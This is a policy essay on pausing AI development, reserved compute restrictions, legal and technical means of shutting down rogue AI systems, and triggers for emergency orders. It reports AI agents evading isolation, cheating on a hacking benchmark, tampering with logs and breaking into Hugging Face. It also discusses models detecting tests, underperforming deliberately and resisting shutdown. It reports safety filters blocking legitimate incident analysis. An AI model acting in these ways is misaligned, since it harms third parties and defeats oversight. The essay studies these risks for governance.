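The best argument for waiting is that a pause can come too early for researchers to make good use of it. Amodei did not see much sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too limited for researchers to study deception, autonomous hacking or loss of control seriously. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he now thinks an extra year or two would be particularly valuable, because safety researchers have something to work on. A commenter quoted by thezvi similarly argued that a year's pause at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing.

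There is also evidence that was not available in 2023. La Tercera reports that in July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. thezvi, who had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, wrote after the incident that the world was at or near a critical point.

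Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the uncertainty is already intolerable. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately rather than wait for a better estimate.

The bridge comparison reflects the size of the risk fairly but leaves out the harm closure would do. Drivers can usually take another route, whereas a deep cut in compute would affect much of the economy. How much this matters depends on which experts are right about the risk. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, argued that the benefits of AI would plainly justify pressing on if the risk were one in a thousand, and plainly would not if it were one in two. Between 1 and 10 percent, he found the answer very unclear. Buterin's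 own estimate was 8 or 9 percent, so it is not surprising that he wanted the option of restricting compute rather than an immediate ban. Someone who accepts the 90 percent figure does not have this reason to wait.

Officials who wait will have more evidence, but it may not be more reliable. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, years of good results may reassure people even though they are no safer. Supporters of waiting have to hope that accidents, or better methods of looking inside models, will reveal what ordinary tests miss.

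In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when developing land is irreversible, the chance of learning more is a reason to wait, because preserved land can still be developed later. This seems at first to support Soares, since governments can lift a restriction after a year but cannot recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Waiting to impose a restriction keeps that option open only if the restriction will still work when the danger appears.

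### What it costs to be ready

Buterin expects that the ability to pause would, by itself, do little harm to developers. It would require chipmakers to add a component, inspectors to check samples of hardware, and three international bodies to sign a message every week. None of this would take chips away from users in normal times.

The political risks are harder to deal with, and no budget for chips and inspectors includes them. Any institution that can stop nine-tenths of the world's AI chips has enormous power, and a thief who learned how to block its signatures could cause a global outage. As thezvi notes, some people denounce even preparatory work on international coordination as "international tyranny". Buterin shares part of this fear. He told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power into one organisation could create a Big Brother that nobody could escape. Requiring three separate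 bodies to sign is partly a check on abuse, but the power could still be misused or become permanent.

Rivals would also have to agree on rules, which is slow even when it costs little. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies to take part, and rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Dawn reported that the company thought a single laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead.

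The best reply is that governments without a planned power will improvise one. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Congress created export controls to govern what leaves the country, and they give little guidance on when a dangerous model may safely return to service. If the alternative is improvised measures like this, a planned power with published conditions may reduce the risk of abuse. But this reply works only if the planned power replaces the improvised ones, because a government that kept both would have more ways to abuse its position.

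### The enforcement pyramid

An older theory of regulation goes further, holding that a severe power can do good while nobody uses it. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most cases should end there. The next levels are warning letters, fines, criminal prosecution and suspension of the company's licence, in that order. The top is permanent loss of the licence.

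The regulator starts with the mildest measures and moves to harsher ones only when the company refuses to cooperate. It returns to milder measures when the company complies. A manager who knows that the company may eventually lose its licence if it refuses to cooperate has good reason to settle during a friendly conversation. The regulator can then be friendly without the manager mistaking this for weakness.

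Ayres and Braithwaite also explained why a severe sanction is not enough by itself. Some regulators can only close a company or leave it alone. The public will not accept the closure of a large employer over a missing report, and the company knows this, so it can safely ignore such a regulator in all but the worst cases. Fines and suspensions make the threat of closure believable because they let the regulator escalate in steps that the public will accept.

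The theory gives one reason for the combination in the FRONTIER Act: an AI developer that could face a suspension order has a stronger incentive to fix a weakness when an auditor first points it out. The theory also supports the graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act.

It fits the soft pause much less well. In the pyramid, a company can avoid the sanctions at the top by behaving properly. Under Buterin's scheme, careful companies' chips would stop along with those of the careless one. Each company would bear only part of the consequences of its own recklessness, and a careful company could still lose its computing power because of a rival. The all-or-nothing design makes exemptions difficult, but it also removes most of the incentive that a threat aimed at one company would provide.

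A rogue AI system might not respond to deterrence. A company keeps the rules because its managers know about the penalty, want to avoid it and expect compliance to spare them. These conditions may not hold for a system that acts on its own, which has no licence to lose and no reason to care about a fine. If shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, knowing about the threat could even give it a reason to hide its behaviour or copy itself sooner. The pyramid also depends on repeated contact, in which a regulator warns, waits and tries something stronger, but a fast emergency may leave time for only one action. A restriction therefore protects against such a system only if it physically limits what the system can do.

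### Acting in time

When Buterin published his proposal, a critic called it naive to expect a cut of that size without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but, Coinlive reported, he argued that his scheme was less difficult than other kinds of pause because it worked through the hardware. Governments would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to defect could not do so quickly and in secret, because it would have to manufacture new chips, which would take months.

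The signature scheme is a good answer to the worry that governments will argue while the danger grows. Once it is in place, any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by withholding its signature, without a treaty, a vote or a police raid on a data centre. However, a chip that had just received the week's signatures could still run for most of another week. That delay is very short by the standards of diplomacy but far too long for a system that can copy itself to outside servers in an hour. More frequent checks would shorten it, but they would also make an ordinary network fault more likely to stop the world's chips by accident.

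A larger problem is that the component would be only in new chips, so the pause would cut compute by 90 percent only after manufacturers had replaced most of the old ones. The warning may come before then, and governments would need some other way to stop the machines already in service. Amodei signed the July statement, which said that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of development. In his September essay he argued that progress had to slow at once. In his view the evidence arrived within two months, before anyone had built the tools, so the premise that governments can act in time was false for 2026. It could still become true later if governments build the tools soon and further warnings come early enough.

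### Restricting now or waiting

The following invented example compares the two policies. Suppose that restricting compute now causes a loss of 10 units and always prevents disaster. Holding the restriction in reserve causes a loss of 1 unit for readiness. There is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and an unstopped disaster causes a loss of 200. If officials catch the danger in time, they impose the restriction, losing 10 units but avoiding the disaster. If the danger isn't real, there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, which also causes a loss of 10.

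Let *p* be the probability that officials catch a real danger in time. The expected cost of the reserve policy, meaning its average cost over many such cases, is

1 + (0.9 × 0.05 × 10) + 0.1 × [10*p* + 200(1 − *p*)] = 21.45 − 19*p*

The first term is the cost of readiness, and the second is the cost of false alarms, which is 0.45. The rest is the cost of the dangerous cases, both those that officials stop and those they do not. If officials stop 90 percent of these cases, the reserve policy costs 4.35, less than half the cost of restricting now. If they stop 50 percent, it costs 11.95 and is the worse choice. The two policies cost the same when *p* is about 60 percent.

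Of the four premises, the one about acting in time matters most. A fall in the success rate from 90 to 50 percent is enough by itself to make the reserve policy the more expensive one. At 90 percent, the reserve policy would still be cheaper if readiness cost six times as much, or if false alarms occurred in up to about two-thirds of the safe cases.

The success rate that the reserve policy needs also depends on the other numbers. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

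| Changed assumption | Success rate at which the policies break even |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Readiness costs 3 | 71% |
| False alarms occur in 20% of safe cases | 67% |
| A restriction costs 5 whenever governments use it | 83% |
| A disaster costs 2,000 | 96% |
| The chance of danger is 20% | 83% |
| The chance of danger is 5% | 16% |

The row for a disaster ten times as bad helps explain why people who fear extinction, such as Scher and colleagues, want a halt before any emergency. To accept waiting, they would need to be almost certain that a reserved power would work, and nobody has grounds for that. The row for a less burdensome restriction reflects Buterin's change of mind about data centres, since the case for waiting weakens as the burden of acting early falls.

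Some of the assumptions favour restricting now. A moratorium might fail, for example if developers moved abroad or found more efficient methods. If it failed in a fifth of the dangerous cases, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 14, and the reserve policy would need a success rate of only 39 percent. A restriction might also have to last for decades, in which case 10 units may be far too low an estimate of its cost. And if restricting now is politically impossible, the alternative to the reserve policy is doing nothing, which has an expected cost of 20 in this example. The reserve policy would then need a success rate of only 8 percent to do better.

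*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of danger also depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed. Routine rules can change that behaviour. If they cut the chance of danger from 10 to 5 percent, the success rate needed to justify waiting would fall from 60 to 16 percent. A government that doubts whether it could stop a dangerous system in time can therefore make its reserve policy much safer by tightening routine rules.

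## Whether a reserved restriction would work when needed

In the worked example above, waiting is the better policy only if officials catch at least about 60 percent of real dangers in time. No government has yet had to cut off a runaway AI system, so nobody can measure the rate. The nearest evidence comes from electricity law, past AI accidents, and the speed at which chips and training methods are changing.

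### Cutting the power

The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says in the news article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", because somebody could pull the plug or block the internet connection. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly.

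They put a power cut last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who would act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely, or the system conceals its activity |
| 2. Disconnect the system and revoke its access | Developer, cloud provider | The system has access that nobody knows about |
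| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network firms to cut the data centre off | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many private firms have to act, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
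| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In an obvious catastrophe, officials might ignore the law. Colgan and colleagues therefore examined an intermediate case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money from them while hiding this from the firm. The original developer can't switch the agent off because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines. But the machines' location is known, which makes a power cut attractive.

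Officials would reach the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have compromised the controls, or the people involved might not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent and multiplying their probabilities into a very small number, because a capable system that resisted shutdown would try to cause them all together.

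If the private firms did not act, the realistic way to cut off a rogue AI's power would be through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules of the power grid do not provide for disconnecting an industrial customer urgently. The people who drafted those rules did not imagine that computing in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could be running somewhere else.

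Even a lawful order to cut power might not stop the machines. On 22 July 2026, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Ashburn, Virginia, the centre of the world's densest cluster of data centres. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (theenergynewsbeat, 2026) reports that the data centres' own controls moved more than 3 gigawatts of demand, about 3 percent of the load on the regional grid, to on-site backup power. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points to a precedent in 2024. Operators install backup power to ride out faults, and it would work just as well against a deliberate cut. Cutting power and banning fuel deliveries would eventually stop the machines, but probably in days rather than minutes, because the generators would first have to run out of fuel.

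During a heatwave in early July, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to leave the grid and use their backup generators so that residents could run air conditioning, according to Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. But the instruction was meant to free up electricity while the data centres kept working.

New legislation could fix much of this for the middling case. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Sobel's clause, which provided for shutdown equipment and regular exercises, would have filled part of that gap for data centres in Britain. No statute would help against a system that could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it, and the Brown report does not address such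 systems.

The record is better when a company cooperates, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) says the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic only to bar foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but complied. An order to a known company with a business to protect therefore has a good chance of working quickly.

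A reserved restriction is more likely to work if officials know which company to apply it to. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff and software stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, an official with the legal power to restrict any developer would not have known which one to restrict.

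### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

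Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the cases, about 80 percent. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 cases: companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

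Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, nobody had put the means in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those cases and technology in 126.

His totals also give a rough idea of how often people use an available stop. One was available in 580 of the 1,213 incidents, and people used it in 238 of those, or 41 percent. This suggests that building the switch may not be the hard part. The real figure is probably higher, though, because a system that somebody stopped before it did any damage seldom gets into the news or the database.

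The split between law and technology is less solid than it appears from the numbers. The great majority of the incidents involve information, such as deepfakes, defamation and biased classification. Under his rules, Perez counted harmful AI-made content on platforms as a legal gap because no law required its removal across borders. He acknowledges that a reader who gave more weight to the technical difficulty of screening such content would reclassify many of these cases. The two models agreed about feasibility only 60 percent of the time before he resolved their differences. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

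The result reverses for systems that act on their own. In 30 of the 35 cases where such a system had no stop in place, the missing element was technology. This does not necessarily contradict the Brown report, which found that the law was the main obstacle, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. In Perez's examples, the missing technology is the ability to recognise a hazard in time, such as a lorry against a bright sky. In the whole set, he found only two systems that resisted being stopped, a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept returning to a political theme after its operators tried to correct it.

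So the study cannot be used to estimate the success rate for a loss-of-control emergency, but it does suggest that stops happen where somebody already has the authority to order them. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence after two crashes, and California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021. Both agencies had powers over aircraft or vehicles before anything went wrong. No agency in the United States has comparable powers over frontier models.

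### How little the law provides

Perez then examined 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Several of these apply to a service or its use and leave the underlying system running. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output.

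Only three of the laws reviewed here provide for stopping an AI system already in operation. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but the firm using the system controls it, and no public authority may press it. The European Commission can separately order a general-purpose model off the market. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no particular body is responsible for preparing for one. Vietnam's law comes closest to assigning all the duties. It requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident, and it lets the authorities require a temporary suspension.

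None of the 40 gives a complete account of how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve, or when the system may restart. None of those in force covers the servers, the chips or the electricity supply. This is a serious gap for AI agents, which consist of a model and a separate program that gives it tasks and connects it to other services. Different firms often run the two parts, and the program may be able to switch to a rival company's model if the first becomes unavailable. Several firms might therefore have to act together, and nobody is responsible for making them do so.

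Perez surveyed rules written for AI and left out general laws that also apply to it, such as vehicle codes. A government with no AI shutdown law may still find the power it needs in another law, as the Commerce Department did in June. The survey is therefore better evidence that governments have not planned for a shutdown than that they cannot order one.

### A shrinking option

Even if a government has good laws, controlling compute could no longer be enough to restrain AI by the time it acts. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Until a dangerous model has been trained, inspectors need to watch only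 the largest clusters. After that, they have to worry about every small cluster that could run it, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 in the estimates that Barnett cites. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, better methods make up for an *n*-fold cut in available compute after ln *n* / ln *r* years. For Buterin's soft pause, *n* is 10 if the cut is 90 percent and 100 if it is 99 percent.

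| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to offset a 90 percent cut | Time to offset a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

If methods improve at the slow end of the range, the effect of even the milder cut would last longer than a two-year pause. At the fast end, developers would regain their old position within about seven months of a 90 percent cut. In practice they would probably take longer, since researchers need compute to test better methods and would lose most of theirs during the pause. But methods also improve before a pause begins, so with each year of waiting, officials would have to find and stop smaller clusters.

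AI chips are spreading, although most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, the majority of it in the United States, and a small number of factories make almost all the best chips. Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips, because inspectors could account for nearly all the world's supply and still miss enough for one dangerous training run. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no formal records.

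He also expects restriction to become politically harder as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to depend on AI, and as AI companies gain more money and influence. He gives no figures for how fast either the chips or the dependence will spread, so governments cannot use these parts of his argument to estimate how long they have.

Barnett lists fifteen developments and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model. He thinks governments could still reverse others, such as company lobbying or a rival state's refusal to accept inspections. Since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, he wants governments to start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, require reports from developers and begin talks between the United States and China.

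None of this would halt AI development. Barnett accepts the reserve argument's claim that getting ready imposes little burden, but he denies that governments can put it off.

### Halting at the last minute

Some of the necessary tools already exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and graded the technology for each. They rated fifteen as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remained, and twelve as medium. They rated the other eight as low, meaning that no working prototype existed.

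The measures ready for use are mostly blunt. Governments can track chip shipments, inspect data centres, restrict what happens inside them and shut down chip factories. Chips that report their location or enforce rules through built-in controls were among the eight measures that were not ready. Buterin's weekly signatures depend on controls of that kind, so a government that had to act soon would probably close entire data centres instead. The grades also cover only technology. A data centre shutdown scores well, but the Brown report explains why American officials might be unable to order one in time.

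The paper's "Last-minute Wake-up" plan is for leaders who do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They would first deal with the immediate emergency. Investigators would find and shut off the machines running the rogue system, while cloud and financial services checked their customers' identities to slow its spread. Fail-safes in power grids and stock markets would limit the damage.

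Governments would then set up a worldwide system to monitor compute. They would strictly limit training, and either switch chips off or allow only tasks that inspectors could verify. They would also ban research into more efficient methods and stop the most capable models from spreading. The authors hope to exempt people's personal computers, but say this may not be possible if dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute.

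Barnett and colleagues think the emergency stage would be fairly straightforward if the system were still confined to data centres. If it had spread widely across personal computers, they do not know whether anyone could shut it down. The second stage would be difficult because rival governments would be trying to agree on inspections during a crisis. Harm might make them more willing to cooperate, but they would have far less time to build the equipment.

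### If other countries carry on

A national halt works well against a system that runs only on machines in that country. It does not need foreign consent, and ending the immediate danger benefits everyone. A halt meant to give researchers more time works less well, because developers elsewhere can use that time to catch up.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their foreign rivals and stop for a year, while the rivals continue at their previous pace. For the first eight months, nobody goes beyond the present frontier. For the last four, foreign companies build the most capable models, and American officials have little authority over them. A country that stops alone therefore delays progress at the frontier by roughly the length of its lead. That delay may be worth having if researchers have urgent work to do, but it is shorter than the one to two years of a soft pause.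 It would be longer if the rivals depended on American technology, and shorter if the halt encouraged them to hurry.

Barnett concludes that prolonged restraint requires international verification. A state that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and a catastrophic model would threaten every country wherever its developer was based. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The comparison is encouraging for large chip clusters, which are bulky and use a great deal of electricity, but much less so for a trained model, which fits on a disk.

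States could act without waiting for a treaty. Barnett and colleagues suggest that, as a last resort, a single state could begin a moratorium on new AI chips, because production depends on a limited number of expensive and fragile factories. They think this possibility alone might push rivals towards an agreement. They also summarise a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Either course could reach beyond a state's own borders, but both involve coercion between powers that already distrust each other.

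### The case for permanent limits

People who doubt that governments would act in time can instead argue for putting the limit in force before it is needed. Scher and colleagues propose doing this through an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the figure that defines a frontier model in the American state laws. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring.

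The agreement would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to run nonstop for about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. The ban would apply from the start, without a trigger, although Scher and colleagues would lift it once development could proceed safely.

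Despite its name, the "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would also restrict access to compute before anyone trained a dangerous system. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for two decades and license AI development according to how much compute it uses.

The great strength of these proposals is that they apply control at the training stage, where it is easiest. Under a ban on dangerous training, nobody has to detect a rogue system, agree that it is out of control and find a judge before it acts. The case for waiting depends on how likely an emergency restriction is to succeed, but that hardly matters here because the agreement is meant to prevent the emergency. Governments could also raise a limit that turned out to be too strict.

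Supporters can also answer the complaint that cutting compute would hurt hospitals and ordinary businesses. Like the plan for inference-only chips, the agreement would let people keep using existing models, so the main loss would be a delay in the benefits of better ones.

The burdens would still be heavy, and supporters openly accept them. States would have to let foreign inspectors check sensitive sites, possibly including military data centres. They would also restrict research into more capable AI, and might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this would greatly expand international authority, but argue that governments that wait will need far more invasive measures, if any still work.

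Critics can reply that a limit that depends on international inspections cannot take effect immediately. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. A single country could impose the limit at home first, but it would then face the problem of acting alone for much longer than it would during a one-year pause. Supporters can fairly answer that chip tracking and data centre inspections need no new technology, so governments could start with those while negotiating the rest.

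More efficient training would also weaken a fixed limit on computation. At the rates Barnett cites, it would take between little more than one year and about four years before developers could get today's 10²⁶-operation results from 10²⁴ operations. The agreement therefore needs its ban on research as much as its ban on large training runs, but the research ban is harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect a better training method that exists only in one person's notebook. Barnett is somewhat reassured that few people can advance the frontier, but restrictions on them would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. A regime that tracks chips and scientists for decades could also become a lasting instrument of control.

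A further weakness is the assumption that existing models are safe to leave running. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. If a model in service today meets this definition, a limit on training would come too late for it, and governments would have to monitor its use or be able to shut it down. Even a government with permanent limits would therefore need a working emergency power for existing models.

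## What could trigger an emergency measure

A government that can shut down AI systems still needs a rule for when officials may do so. If the rule is triggered too late, even a well-rehearsed shutdown will not help. If ordinary faults can trigger it, officials will either shut down useful systems or get used to ignoring the trigger.

Existing laws, bills and company policies rely on five kinds of trigger.

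| Trigger | What it measures | How early it comes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used, or what they cost | Before or during training | Every frontier model meets it, and better methods let dangerous models stay below it |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | What a model can do when testers ask | Usually before release | Testers miss an ability, or the model cheats or holds back |
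| Observed behaviour | What a system does, such as evading its monitors | After something has gone wrong, perhaps before anyone is hurt | Nobody notices, or a minor fault looks serious |
| Harm done | Deaths, injuries or money lost | Last | The harm is too fast or too large for a response |
| An official's judgement | One person's overall view of the danger | Whenever the official chooses | The official hesitates, or acts without good reason |

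### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test for all five, because both companies involved have published detailed accounts. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the safeguards on its public models, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on 21 July, that the agents had found an unknown flaw in software on its research network, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the tasks.

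OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller explanation. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. But some had read that the scoring program also checked how a model reached its answer, and they told the others. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to get past this check, even though OpenAI's version of the program did not contain it. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating.

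Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from false ones, flagged the intrusion. Staff then removed the agents, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

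Inside OpenAI, however, the agents moved further into the company's research network between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a computing cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

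### Compute and test results

Compute is the easiest of the five to measure, because chips leave records and a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it as the trigger for a pause, both for this reason and because officials can act on it before a dangerous ability appears. They mention proposals that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations for a training run or 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. A cluster of that size running at full speed would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, so officials would need to watch for the cluster rather than the run to get much warning.

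A compute threshold suits a permanent limit on training, but crossing one is a poor sign of an emergency. Every frontier model crosses the threshold, on a date its developer planned long before, whether or not the model is dangerous. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has released to the public. A compute threshold would probably have covered both models or neither.

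Compute works much better as a filter for routine duties, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to pay for an unnecessary audit. The AI Kill Switch Act uses compute to help decide which companies must maintain an off switch, but bases the decision to use the switch on other evidence.

The filter still needs regular adjustment as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing the adjustments on broad tests of ability. If the best models once needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs only a quarter of that, officials would lower the threshold to a quarter of its old level, or somewhat further because the tests are imprecise.

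The same authors reject test results as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. A model may also behave differently during testing. Perez cites experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed. He also cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

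Even an accurate test result may not indicate an emergency, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from intruders. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A high score on a hacking test is a good reason to control who can use a model and to watch it closely, but a weak reason to shut it down for everyone.

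### Behaviour, harm and judgement

Behaviour is better evidence of loss of control because it shows what a system is doing. It can also appear early. An OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That would have been ample time for a shutdown order or a much milder measure. But the people who see the behaviour must understand it and know whom to tell, and that did not happen at OpenAI.

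Behaviour triggers can also be too sensitive. If every frontier model cheats on some tests, a rule that treats any cheating as an emergency would always apply to the whole industry. Lawmakers have to distinguish an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in a spreadsheet from one that is taking over a network, and the difference is mostly how far the agent can get.

Harm is a clearer trigger because courts and insurers have long counted deaths and estimated losses, and a company would find it hard to dispute that ten people had died. A harm trigger works well when the early harm is small compared with what may follow. For example, aviation regulators can ground an aircraft model after two crashes and prevent a third. A harm trigger works badly when the first disaster is the one regulators most need to prevent, or when a system spreads before anyone can add up the damage. The July break-in would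 not have met any harm trigger now under discussion, because nobody died and neither company has reported losses near $100 million.

An official's judgement can cover dangers that no drafter foresaw. South Korea's shutdown power allows for such judgement, since somebody has to predict the imminent harm. Under Vietnam's law the trigger is a serious incident, except, Perez notes, for systems that were already running when the law took effect. The authorities may ask for those systems to be suspended once they decide that there is a risk of serious harm.

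The American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows the drawback of having no defined trigger. The Commerce Department cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Both sides raised relevant facts, but no rule determined which facts should decide the matter.

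### The American and British definitions

The AI Kill Switch Act relies mainly on behaviour, with harm as an alternative. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
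- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights. None of these counts as loss of control if it happens in structured testing.

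Only the last item has a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that skipped a check and hid this from the software monitoring it would have concealed an action, so the Secretary could in principle issue an order. The order would have to be proportionate, so a complete shutdown would be hard to defend. But if such incidents are common, the list will do little to limit the power to issue orders, and the decision will depend mostly on the Secretary's judgement.

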